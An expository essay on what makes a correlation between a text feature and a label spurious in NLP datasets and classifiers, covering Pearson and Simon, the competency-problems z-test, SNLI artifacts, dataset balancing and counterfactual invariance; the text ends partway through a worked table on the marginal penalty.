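# When is a correlation between a text feature and a label spurious? The judgment behind the statistics

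## What does calling a correlation spurious add to the statistics?

A spurious correlation is a statistical association that seems to mean more than it does. In statistics, where the phrase began, it usually means that two quantities vary together although neither affects the other. Machine learning researchers later applied it to a fault in trained programs, where a program sorts or scores texts using a property that should not affect the result. A program that judges whether film reviews are favourable may rely on the film's title, and one that scores a chat assistant's answers may give longer answers higher scores regardless of their content. Critics call such properties spurious features, and many researchers try to find them and remove their influence. However, critics use the word "spurious" in different senses, and it is not obvious that anyone could determine from data alone which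 properties deserve the term.

### The terms, and two hundred replies

A *feature* is any property of a text, such as a word, a name, its tone or its length. A *label* is the category or score that someone assigns to a text, such as "favourable" or "toxic". A *classifier* is a program that assigns labels to texts. Its developers train it on many labelled texts, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A *reward model* is similar, but it scores how good an answer is and usually learns from people's choices between answers.

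Two things *correlate*, in the broad sense used here, when knowing one changes the probability of the other. Suppose a company has raters mark 200 replies to customers, 100 polite and 100 blunt, as "good" or "not good". They mark 70 of the polite replies good and 40 of the blunt ones. A reply picked at random from the 200 then has a 55% chance of being marked good, while a polite reply has a 70% chance. The odds of "good" are 70 to 30 for polite replies and 40 to 60 for blunt ones, so the odds ratio is 3.5, which is a strong association by the standards of the field. For comparison, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, report an odds ratio of 2.86 between the word "never" and the label "contradiction" in MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

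The gap between polite and blunt replies is also unlikely to be due to chance, since it is more than four times its standard error. A classifier that used only tone, calling every polite reply good and every blunt one not good, would match the raters on 130 of the 200 replies, while one that called every reply good would match them on 110. The correlation therefore exists and a program could use it to predict the ratings, but these figures don't show whether it is spurious.

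### An association without a direct cause

The International Encyclopedia of Statistical Science traces the term back at least to the statistician Karl Pearson in 1897. In a passage reproduced in the lecture slide *Pearson's Shock*, he observes that pooling unlike groups will produce some correlation even if none of them has any "organic correlation" within itself, and that this correlation "may properly be called spurious". *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule* (Aldrich, 1995) follows the idea through the work of Pearson and G. Udny Yule.

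The causal wording came later. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, cites a 1954 paper by the economist Herbert Simon for the idea that a correlation is spurious when it arises without a direct causal explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives the example of a barometer. A fall in air pressure causes both the drop in the mercury and the storm that tends to follow, so the two are correlated even though the drop does not cause the storm. Air pressure is a *confounding factor*, and once a forecaster knows it, the barometer reading adds nothing to the forecast.

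We need the idea of an *intervention* to distinguish the barometer from a real cause. An intervention sets a variable to some value by overriding its usual causes, while leaving the rest of the causal machinery alone. Pushing the barometer's mercury down by hand would not bring on a storm, so the reading does not cause the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains interventions with a gas grill. If someone forces the flame low by some outside means, the meat comes out rare but the gas knob stays where it was, so the flame affects how the meat cooks but not the knob's position. A *counterfactual* is the matching claim about a single case, such as that a piece of meat cooked well done over a high flame would have been rare if the flame had been low.

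The same exercise works on sentences. Eisenstein imagines reviewers who like pizza, so "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with favourable reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" usually leaves the review favourable, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it unfavourable. By Simon's standard, the correlation with "pizza" is spurious and the one with "amazing" is not.

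The polite replies could be an example of either. Suppose some writers are careful and others hasty, careful writers tend to be polite, and raters ignore tone. The counts might then be as follows.

| Replies marked good | Careful writers | Hasty writers | All writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 64 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 70 of 100 |
| Blunt | 16 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 40 of 100 |

Raters mark careful writers' replies good 80% of the time and hasty writers' replies good 30% of the time, whether the replies are polite or blunt. This is Pearson's mixture, because tone and label are unrelated within each group but strongly correlated when the groups are pooled. Rewriting a blunt reply politely would not change any rater's label. Now suppose that the writers are all alike and the raters prefer polite replies, so that rewriting the blunt replies politely would raise the number marked good from 40 to 70.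 The totals in the right-hand column would be the same. The correlation is spurious in Simon's sense in the first case but not in the second, and nobody could tell from the totals which case holds.

In Simon's sense, then, the word "spurious" adds to the statistics a claim about what would happen under an intervention. That claim is factual, and someone could test it by rewriting the replies, showing them to new raters and counting the results. If "spurious" always had this sense, calling a feature spurious would require causal knowledge but nothing more contentious. Machine learning researchers, however, seldom use the word in only this sense. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found a causal account of the term in only 12 of the 287 papers they surveyed.

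### Three senses in research on language

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) starts from the same basic definition (correlated but not causally related), then lists three others that NLP researchers use in practice.

Schwartz and Stanovsky call the first *ingenuine*, meaning that a feature correlates with a label for no apparent reason. In SNLI, an older collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI, the words "cat" and "sleeping" correlate with "contradiction", though nothing about cats makes one sentence contradict another. Such patterns often come from the way people produced the data. Schwartz and Stanovsky find this definition appealing but somewhat subjective, because whether a reason is apparent depends on who is judging. The word "not" also correlates with contradiction, and the reason is obvious, since negating a sentence is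 one way to contradict it. Yet many researchers list "not" among the spurious cues.

In a second sense, *ungeneralizable*, a feature is spurious if it works for the examples at hand but fails in general, whatever the reason. This sense is less objective than it looks because, as Schwartz and Stanovsky point out, it comes with a threshold in practice. Researchers look for features strongly associated with a label, often using pointwise mutual information, which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Politeness and "good" occur together about 1.27 times as often as independence would predict, but the measure has no built-in cutoff for deciding whether that is high.

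The third sense, *every-word*, removes the threshold. Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, so in a clean dataset each word would be equally likely to appear under each label. On this view, a correlation between "amazing" and a label is spurious, just as one between "cat" and a label is. If "please" correlates with "good" because polite replies use the word more often than blunt ones, that correlation is spurious whatever "good" means.

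Even easy cases can be classified differently under the three senses. The word "amazing" correlates with favourable reviews for a good reason, so the correlation is not spurious in the first sense. Sarcasm and negation can still make the word misleading, so a strict reader of the second sense might call the correlation spurious, and it is spurious in the third sense.

Later papers have added definitions without agreeing on one. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) keeps the causal wording, giving the example of a blue background that helps a program recognize boats. It proves that relying on such features can improve performance on data like the training data. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) equates "spurious" with "surprising", meaning that two factors go together in the new training data although they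 were independent in the much broader data the language model was first trained on.

Ravuru and Srivastava give the barest definition, in which a feature *a* and a label *y* form a spurious correlation whenever P(*y* given *a*) differs from P(*y*). This covers every informative feature, including the ones the task is about. If the task were to find correct answers, correctness would qualify. The formula contains no judgment about what the task requires, but their method adds one through its prompt. It first prompts a language model for surface patterns that recur in the texts but are "not logically necessary" for the task. An optional filter then removes patterns that are too common under a label, on the ground that these probably belong to the label's definition.

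The same study also distinguishes a correlation in the data from a classifier's reliance on it, two things that many discussions confuse. When Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model edit suspect patterns out of sentence pairs, the edits shifted the predictions of BERT, a language model from 2018, for nine of ten patterns, and those of its successor RoBERTa for six. A developer can learn from this which features a classifier uses, but not whether it should use them.

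### One table, two tasks

We have not yet said what "good" means for the 200 replies. If the company wants to know which replies are factually correct, courtesy should make no difference, because a polite reply can still be false, and a classifier that relies on tone is relying on a spurious feature. If the company wants to know which replies are fit to send to a customer, courtesy should count, because a rude reply may be unfit to send even if its facts are correct. A classifier that ignored tone would then leave out something relevant. The raters' counts, 70 and 40, are the same in both cases.

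Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, define spurious correlations relative to the intended task. They single out the input features "considered relevant" to solving the task in the intended way, and call a correlation between any other feature and the target spurious. Their running example is a set of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. The background is spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, but if the task is to classify by habitat, the background becomes relevant and the bird's features become spurious. The strength of a correlation doesn't settle whether it is spurious, since Steinmann and colleagues allow that even a perfect correlation can be. Whether it holds outside the dataset doesn't settle this either, since waterbirds do spend more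 time on water and the background can still be spurious.

The two tasks differ in their *relevance judgment*, the decision about which changes to a text should change its label and which should not. Developers rarely write this decision down in full. Bell and Wang describe a developer who wants a "true function" from inputs to outputs, but finds it too complex to specify and so collects examples of it. Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples. In the reply data, for example, a function based on tone and one based on facts might agree on many cases.

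### The label raters gave and the label a text ought to get

Even an intervention would not settle whether the correlation is spurious. In the version of the example where raters favor politeness, rewriting the blunt replies politely, without changing any factual claim, gets 30 more of them marked "good". Politeness caused the raters' verdict, so the correlation is genuine in Simon's sense. It is genuine under both tasks, because the experiment and its result are the same in each. Yet a company that wanted to know about factual correctness would still call the feature spurious.

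Distinguishing two labels resolves the puzzle. The *recorded label* is the one that raters or users gave. The *intended label* is the one a text should get under the task its designers had in mind. Courtesy affects the recorded label in both versions. If the task is to judge factual correctness, courtesy does not affect the intended label, so whenever a polite rewrite changes a reply's recorded label from "not good" to "good", at least one of those two recorded labels must be wrong. If the task is to judge whether a reply is fit to send, both can be right.

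A causal account of text data has to specify which label it is about, and the choice is easy to miss. Eisenstein notes in an aside that one can treat the label as a cause of the text, if the writer had it in mind while writing, or as an effect, since an annotator has to read the text to arrive at a label "regardless of the writer's intentions". The recorded label is the annotator's. An experiment on annotators can show what influences their labels, but one must already know something about the intended label to tell whether they were following the task.

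### Two kinds of "ought", and two theses

A relevance judgment is *normative*, meaning that it concerns what ought to be so, but the word covers two kinds of standard. One is a standard for correct labelling. "Recieve" ought to be labelled "misspelled", and a photograph of a duck in a car park ought to be labelled "waterbird". These are claims about which answer is right, and they have no moral content. The other is an ethical standard, about how people ought to treat each other or what is worth wanting. A company may adopt the standard "fit to send to a customer" for commercial reasons, while someone else may believe that customers are owed courtesy. Both will count tone as relevant, but only the second has an ethical reason for doing so.

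People who say that spuriousness is subjective often combine two claims. The *weak thesis* is that a feature is spurious only relative to a task, so every verdict of spuriousness rests on a judgment of relevance that the data do not supply. The *strong thesis* is that defining the task is itself a value judgment when the labels are evaluative, meaning that they appraise a text or what it describes, as "toxic", "wrong" and "helpful" do.

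Bell and Wang endorse something close to the weak thesis when they write that a correlation is rarely spurious because of a property of the data and more often because of what a developer or user intends. They lean towards the strong thesis when they call the choice among reasons for objecting to a correlation "value-laden". Eisenstein argues more cautiously that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge about the language and causal structure of the task. But this can be ordinary factual knowledge, which experts have and others can check, and needing it is different from needing to make a decision.

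The weak thesis would fail if some criterion could separate spurious features from legitimate ones without anyone first saying what the labels are for. The every-word view is one candidate, since it makes "please" spurious under either reading of "good". The strong thesis could fail even if the weak one held. Perhaps designers can define the task for "toxic" just by describing how some group of people uses the word, without committing themselves to any values of their own.

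## Is every correlation between a single word and a label spurious?

If every correlation between a single word and a label were spurious, counting words and labels would be enough to find the spurious features. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that every such correlation is spurious in any task that requires understanding language. They complain that researchers had collected many spurious features without explaining how these differ from features that legitimately predict a label.

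### Why a word alone should predict nothing

Gardner and colleagues argue that readers understand a sentence by combining many pieces, each of which tells them little on its own. "Amazing" is praise in "an amazing film" but not in "it's amazing that anyone paid for this". Competent speakers know that negation, sarcasm and metaphor can change what a word conveys, so they would not call a review favourable just because it contains "amazing". A program that does so has learned how often reviewers use the word in praise, but not how words combine. Gardner and colleagues count that frequency as *extra-linguistic* information. They conclude that a test of language understanding should not let a program find the label from single words.

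The definition represents each text as a long list of features x₁, x₂ and so on, each equal to 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if not. The label y is 1 for "favourable" and 0 for "unfavourable". A task is a *competency problem* if p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature, so exactly half of the texts containing any given word are favourable. With three labels, each label's share is a third.

The conclusion is stronger than the premise about context. If sarcasm and negation reverse "amazing" in one review out of ten, the word still makes a favourable label 90% likely. The word would be uninformative only if the reversing contexts were as common as the ordinary ones, which they aren't in film reviews. Gardner and colleagues accept that a real review containing "amazing" is more likely than not to be favourable. Their claim makes more sense as a rule for designing tests. An examiner spreads the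 correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D so that a student gains nothing by always picking C, and can do so without any belief about how often C is true in the world.

### How a small bias becomes detectable

Real datasets break this rule, and Gardner and colleagues use a simple model to explain why. In the model, a person draws texts from a collection that satisfies the definition. If a text has the feature and a negative label, they throw it back with probability r and draw again. Otherwise they keep it. Gardner and colleagues use this process to approximate the results of human habits, not to describe how anyone actually builds a dataset.

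Let f be the share of texts in the original collection that have the feature. On any draw, the chance of getting and keeping a positive text with the feature is f/2. The chance of getting a negative one is also f/2, but the person keeps it only with probability 1 − r, which makes f(1 − r)/2. A rejected text just leads to a fresh draw under the same conditions, so it does not affect the ratio between the two. Among the texts with the feature that end up in the dataset, the positive share is therefore

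p(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = (f/2) / (f/2 + f(1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r).

The frequency f cancels out. When r is 0, the share is one half, as the definition requires, and it rises to 1 as r rises to 1. If the person rejects one negative text in five, r is 0.2 and the share is 1/1.8, or about 0.556.

To find out whether a word's labels are more uneven than chance would make them, Gardner and colleagues compute a standard statistic,

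z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share of a label among the word's n occurrences and p₀ is the share that the definition requires. For two labels and r = 0.2, the expected z is about 0.11 times the square root of n. It is 1.1 for a word that occurs 100 times and 2.5 for one that occurs 500 times. When researchers test thousands of words at once, luck will make some of them look biased, so Gardner and colleagues apply a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. With 28,000 words and an error rate of 0.01, a word needs a z of about 4.96. A word with this mild bias gets there at about 2,000 occurrences.

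Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because the share stays centred on 0.556 and only the scatter around it shrinks. The variance is p(1 − p)/n, or (1 − r)/((2 − r)²n) in terms of r. The paper's formula mistakenly squares the fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)², which would roughly halve the standard deviation at r = 0.2, but this doesn't affect the test. Hiring more annotators helps if their habits differ enough to cancel out, but not with habits they share, such as those they pick up from the same instructions.

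In the model, the bias stays the same size as the dataset grows, but the chance of detecting it increases. Gardner and colleagues nonetheless describe this result by saying that datasets deviate more from competency problems as they grow. A high z is strong evidence that a word's labels are uneven, but they may be only slightly uneven.

### Artifacts in SNLI

Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, whose sentence pairs each consist of a *premise* and a *hypothesis*. Its labels are *entailment*, when the premise implies the hypothesis, *contradiction* and *neutral*. An *artifact* is a pattern that comes from how people made a dataset. Earlier searches for artifacts ranked words by pointwise mutual information. Because SNLI has equal numbers of each label, this is equivalent to ranking words by p̂ alone, so words that occur only once rise to the top unless someone adds a frequency cutoff.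 The z statistic takes frequency into account. With three labels and a threshold of 4.96, a word that occurs 100 times needs about 57% of its occurrences under one label to count as an artifact, while a word that occurs 50,000 times needs only 34.4%.

Far more words crossed the threshold than the earlier searches had suggested. The best-known is "nobody". Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, count 2,368 training pairs with "nobody" labelled as contradictions and 13 with any other label, which gives a z of about 68. People wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, and the easiest way to contradict "A boy in a large pool" is to write "Nobody is in a pool", an example from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025). The same paper traces other artifacts to similar shortcuts. People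 wrote entailed sentences by replacing a specific noun with a general one such as "a human" or "an animal", and neutral sentences by adding a purpose or an outcome, as in "waiting for" or "is winning". But some of the highest scores in Gardner and colleagues' analysis belong to ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which correlate with neutral, and "there", which correlates with entailment.

Gardner and colleagues then tested whether classifiers pick up these leanings. They gave single-word inputs to two models, ALBERT trained on SNLI and RoBERTa trained on RTE, a dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, the model's average probability for the label was higher on the high-z words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, the difference for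 entailment was 2.2 points. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

Serrano and colleagues have better evidence on that point, because they used ordinary test examples. They compared a model's accuracy on texts where a word appears with its usual label and on texts where it appears with an unusual one. RoBERTa models trained on SNLI, and others trained to detect duplicate questions on Quora, were more accurate on the texts with the usual labels, by a margin that chance would produce less than once in 10¹⁶ trials. So these classifiers relied at least partly on the correlations, though this result doesn't show whether they should have.

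### Later uses of the test

*Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) turned the test into a tool for cleaning data. Its method, *z-filtering*, builds a new dataset in batches. Before each batch, a program computes z from the texts it has already admitted and lists the most biased features for each label. It then rejects any new text that contains a feature listed for its label. The filter can be wasteful. When Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on SNLI and used it to write new pairs, the filter rejected about 85% of them.

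Training on their best version of SNLI raised a BERT classifier's accuracy from 80.3% to 82.8% on SNLI-hard, a set of test pairs that a classifier could not label correctly from the hypothesis alone. On the ordinary SNLI test set, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 88.1%. The gain and the loss are about the same size, so calling the result an improvement means deciding that the hard pairs are a better measure of the task.

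Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka (2023), in *JAMP*, applied the test earlier, while building their dataset. They generated Japanese sentence pairs about time from templates, checked the words' scores, and changed the vocabulary and templates until most words fell below the threshold. This is feasible when researchers control every word, but harder when a language model writes the texts, as Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *FinNLI*, found with a dataset about company finances. Before filtering, their highest score was 94.7, between the word "may" and the neutral label. After filtering, it was 35.2, between the entailment label and pairs whose sentences share more than half their words. They acknowledge that models can still exploit the remaining correlations.

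The problem also persists when language models replace human writers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had several models write new hypotheses for SNLI. Classifiers given only the hypothesis were 86% to 96% accurate, and more than 10,000 of the contradictions that GPT-4 wrote contained the phrase "swimming in a pool".

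### Where someone has to decide what matters

None of this yet shows that a correlation is spurious without someone judging what is relevant to the task. The z statistic measures departure from an even split, which is itself an assumption. Gardner and colleagues openly tie that assumption to the goal. They write that if the goal is to sort film reviews accurately, the tendency of "amazing" to appear in favourable ones is useful, but if the goal is to build a machine that understands how people express sentiment, the same word is "a red herring that must be controlled for". The reviews and the counts are the same under both goals, as the raters' counts were under both readings of "good", so we judge relevance when we choose the goal.

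An advantage of this judgment over most others is that it treats every word alike. Someone who wants to test understanding decides once that no single word should settle a label, and doesn't have to ask whether "cat" is more legitimate than "not". But Gardner and colleagues make an exception. They also tested a grammar problem in which a program has to decide whether a phrase belongs with a verb, as in "ate spaghetti with forks", or with a noun, as in "ate spaghetti with meatballs". Each feature was a verb paired with a preposition. "Have" with "of" scored very high because the phrase almost always belongs with the noun ("we have pictures of the house"). They say in a footnote that this is not an artifact, since "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic phrases.

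Exempting "have, of" is surely right, but they relied on their knowledge of English to do it. Judged by the number alone, "have, of" would be among the artifacts. They could reply that the exemption fits their reasoning, since context can reverse "amazing" but hardly ever "have, of". Someone then has to find out how easily context can reverse each feature, and decide how rare reversals must be for a feature to count as legitimate.

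The answer also depends on what counts as a feature. Gardner and colleagues call the notion of a "simple feature" somewhat arbitrary, though they think single words are an uncontroversial place to start. One of Sugimoto and colleagues' templates pairs a sentence like "Ellen achieved her goal within six years" with "Ellen achieved her goal within five years", and the second follows only if its number is at least as large as the first. If the numbers run from one to nine and all 81 combinations are equally common, "nine" occurs in 17 of them, and 9 of those 17 are entailments, close to the overall rate of 45 in 81. The word alone therefore gives a program almost no help in predicting the label. Yet "nine in the second sentence" guarantees entailment, because the number in the first sentence can't be larger. The dataset therefore has a glaring artifact if a simple feature can include a word's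 position, but looks nearly clean otherwise.

Researchers who use the test make these choices too, usually in a sentence or two. Wu and colleagues begin by selecting features that are "known to be task-independent", including the number of words the two sentences share. Magomere and colleagues add the number of financial terms in the hypothesis. Both choices are reasonable, but the researchers make them before computing any statistic, and shared words are at least debatable, since a sentence that repeats part of another often does follow from it. Serrano and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Competency Problems*, limit the general claim to inference and duplicate questions, where they think it "relatively uncontroversial" that a single word should be uninformative. In both tasks the label describes a relation between two texts, so it is easy to see why a word in one of them should not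 decide it. Serrano and colleagues do not extend the claim to sentiment, the main example in Gardner and colleagues' argument.

### Word pairs and longer combinations

Schwartz and Stanovsky object that the argument, if it works at all, also applies to phrases, because context can reverse the meaning of "very good" as easily as that of "good". They illustrate this with a tiny sentiment dataset.

| Use | Text | Label |
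|---|---|---|
| Training | very good | positive |
| Training | very bad | negative |
| Training | not good | negative |
| Training | not bad | positive |
| Test | not very good | negative |
| Test | good | positive |

In the training texts each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' definition. A program could learn from it what "not" means, but it could also memorize the four pairs and score perfectly in training, so balancing the words has not removed every shortcut. A program that memorized them would get "not very good" wrong, because it has learned that "very good" is positive, and would have to guess at "good".

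Serrano and colleagues found something like this in real data. They weighted texts instead of deleting them, choosing the weights to bring the labels for thousands of words closer to an even split. In SNLI, the average gap between a word's label shares and an even split fell from 0.057 to 0.040. But for 200 randomly chosen word pairs, the gap between the pairs' labels and the overall distribution grew from 0.059 to 0.122. Models trained on the reweighted texts still did much better when words appeared with their usual labels, including small models that had never seen any other text. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the word pairs reintroduce the old bias.

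Combinations of weak cues can also reveal answers even when no single cue does. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, point out that Gardner and colleagues' test examines only one feature at a time. They trained simple statistical classifiers on surface features, mostly words and word pairs, from 19 benchmarks for large language models, covering subjects from law to moral judgment. On nine of the benchmarks, the classifiers agreed with the correct answers noticeably more than expected by chance. Some families of language models also did better on the questions that the classifiers got right. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not regard this as conclusive, since those questions may just have been easier.

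Gardner and colleagues can accept most of this. They never claimed that balancing words removes every shortcut, and they say that researchers may want to control for more complex features as well. Removing some shortcuts may still be worthwhile, and Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves agree that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and help models generalize. Gardner and colleagues also examined a subset of SNLI examples classed as ambiguous based on a model's behavior during training. Earlier work had shown that these examples make better training material, and Gardner and colleagues found far fewer biased words in them than in a random sample of the same size. The examples probably differ from the rest in other ways too, so the better results may not come from having fewer biased words.

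Their more ambitious argument is that balancing has no good stopping point. If balancing single words is not enough, researchers must also balance pairs, then triples, and so on. If they continue up to the length of the longest text in the dataset, every whole text appears equally often with every label, and there is nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the *exclusive or* function, or XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Its four cases are balanced for single inputs. To balance the pairs as well, they add four longer cases that begin with an extra symbol, written N here.

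| Original input | Label | Added input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | N 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | N 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | N 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | N 1 1 | 1 |

Each pair now occurs once with each label, but the eight cases still follow a rule. The rule is to compute XOR and reverse the answer whenever N is present, so N works much like "not". A program that can use three symbols together could learn this, so the example does not quite support Schwartz and Stanovsky's conclusion that no model could learn the function. The information is now in triples rather than pairs, which is what someone testing how meanings combine would want. It disappears only when balancing goes so far that the same complete input carries both labels.

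That limit is real, but Gardner and colleagues' definition doesn't reach it. The definition covers only single features, and both XOR and the four sentiment phrases satisfy it while leaving plenty to learn. The objection does establish that stopping at single features needs a justification. "Context can change it" applies to pairs as much as to words, so the justification has to be something else, such as which shortcuts today's models use or what the test is supposed to measure. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes all the spurious correlations while keeping enough to learn from.

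### Default meanings

Even if such a level exists, Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that anyone should want it. Writers leave most of what they mean unsaid. One estimate they cite is that a text states only 12% of the information it conveys, and readers fill in the rest with likely assumptions. In 2022, a sensible person who was asked for the name of the president of the United States would say Joe Biden. But the answer was Donald Trump if the conversation was about 2019, and Josiah Bartlet if it was about the first season of *The West Wing*. Readers also assume, unless told otherwise, that a person who receives a gift is happy and that an elephant is taller than a zebra. All of these associations can mislead in some context, so by Gardner and colleagues' reasoning a clean dataset would not let a program do better by relying on them. Schwartz and Stanovsky think that using such *fallback* meanings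 when the context gives no help is a central part of understanding language.

In SNLI, for example, the word "favorite" is strongly correlated with the neutral label. Serrano and colleagues explain that the premises in SNLI describe photographs, which rarely reveal anyone's preferences. A hypothesis that the boy is holding his favorite toy is therefore likely to be neither implied nor contradicted by the premise. A person who saw only the hypothesis, but knew that the premises describe photographs, would be right to guess "neutral". That guess would rest on a correct belief about photographs, even though the word has no bearing on inference in general.

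A defender of the every-word view can reply that a person can have a default without understanding. For example, someone may know what "amazing" usually means but never notice when it means something else. To test for understanding, an examiner needs texts in which the default fails as often as it succeeds. Models can learn the defaults from the enormous amounts of ordinary text used to train them before they are trained on labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky also concede that balancing may leave a more specific association intact. A dataset could remove the link between Biden and "president" in general while keeping the link between Biden and "president in 2022".

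This reply works well for test sets but less well for training sets, which Gardner and colleagues say only that we would "presumably" want to balance too. It also means that "amazing" is a shortcut only for the purposes of testing. Both sides could use an example from Schwartz and Stanovsky, who entered the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" into a RoBERTa sentiment classifier. The classifier labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, though a reader can't tell from the sentence whether the surprise was pleasant. Gardner and colleagues would blame the influence of "great" and "surprise". Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather let the classifier decline to answer, or ask for more context, than have it unlearn what those words usually suggest.

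Schwartz and Stanovsky make one exception, for social biases. Texts about some professions mention men more often than women, and a program can learn from this to assume that a person in such a job is a man. This assumption has the same form as the default about elephants and zebras, and it too will often produce the right guess. But Schwartz and Stanovsky want models not to learn it, because relying on it can harm people. Here they no longer object to balancing, although they doubt that it will be enough. So they too must decide which correlations to keep and which to remove, and they decide partly by what they think a program ought not to assume about people.

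## Does counterfactual invariance tell us which features are spurious?

Someone who has decided that a feature should not count, as Schwartz and Stanovsky do for social stereotypes, still needs a way to check whether a classifier uses it. Balancing words is an imprecise way to do this because it treats all words alike. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) instead ask whether the classifier's output would change if that one feature changed. They wanted to make sense of *stress tests*, in which a developer changes a supposedly irrelevant part of a text, such as "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", and checks whether a sentiment classifier gives the same answer.

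### One change and whatever follows from it

Let X be a text and Y its label. Veitch and colleagues add a third variable, Z, for information that should not influence the prediction. They write X(z) for the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′ that Z can take, apart from cases of probability zero.

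The texts X(z) and X(z′), a counterfactual pair, can differ in more than one word. If Z is a film's genre, changing it from comedy to romance might replace Adam Sandler with Hugh Grant in the review, but it would also change the plot summary and the jokes the reviewer quotes. An editor who swaps only the names gets a rough approximation of the pair.

The equation constrains the predictor but includes no term for the label. A predictor that gives every text the same score satisfies it for any Z, so a developer has to look for the most accurate predictor among the invariant ones.

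### Three parts of a text and two directions of cause

Veitch and colleagues work out what an invariant predictor can use by dividing the text according to its causal relations with Y and Z. They don't need to know which words belong to which part. In one of their examples, Y is whether shoppers vote a product review helpful and Z is the review's sentiment. The text might then divide as follows.

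| Part of the text | Does Z affect it? | Does it affect Y? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected part | No | It may | Details about sizing |
| Inert part | It may | No | "Great shoes!" rather than "Bad shoes!" |
| Shared part | Yes | Yes | Extra detail that an enthusiastic reviewer adds |

A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it relies only on the unaffected part. Veitch and colleagues prove that this part is well defined whenever Z is discrete, with values such as "comedy" and "romance".

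In this example the text causes the label, because shoppers vote after reading. Veitch and colleagues call this the *causal direction*. With star ratings, the label causes the text, because a reviewer writes to express an opinion they already have of the film. In this *anti-causal* case, the inert part is whatever the label does not affect. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives a simple rule based on how people collect the data. The direction is causal if the text comes first and someone then labels it. By that rule the 200 customer replies are causal, since raters read them before marking them. Film reviews could be either, since, as Eisenstein noted, the label may be the writer's own or an annotator's.

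Y and Z can also be associated through confounding or *selection*, without either affecting the other. An example of confounding is that if books tend to be reviewed more positively than other products, and book buyers are also more likely to vote reviews helpful, sentiment and helpfulness will be correlated because both depend on the type of product. In selection, the label and Z both influence which texts enter the dataset. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will look better in the dataset than it really is. In both cases, a classifier can gain accuracy by using the inert part as a clue to Z.

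### What a developer can check in ordinary data

Ordinary data never include both members of a counterfactual pair, because the writer wrote only one of them. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive *signatures*, patterns that the outputs of any invariant predictor must show if the causal graph is right.

In the anti-causal case, if fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than horror fans, a classifier that ignores genre will still give romantic comedies higher scores on average, because their reviews are more favourable. Among reviews with the same star rating, though, genre should make no difference to the scores, so f(X) should be independent of Z given Y. In the causal direction with confounding, the part of the text that Z doesn't affect has no connection with Z, so f(X) should be independent of Z without conditioning on Y. In the causal direction with selection, f(X) should again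 be independent of Z given Y, provided the association is what Veitch and colleagues call "purely spurious".

A penalty added to the training objective is meant to push a classifier towards a signature. It uses *maximum mean discrepancy*, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions that is zero when they are the same. The *marginal penalty* measures this distance between the classifier's outputs for one value of Z and its outputs for the other. The *conditional penalty* does this separately among the texts with each label and adds up the results.

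The polite and blunt replies can illustrate the marginal penalty if we also record whether each reply is factually correct. Suppose half the replies of each tone are correct, and raters like both politeness and correctness.

| Replies marked good | Correct | Incorrect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 70 of 100 |
| Blunt | 28 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 40 of 100 |
| All | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 110 of 200 |

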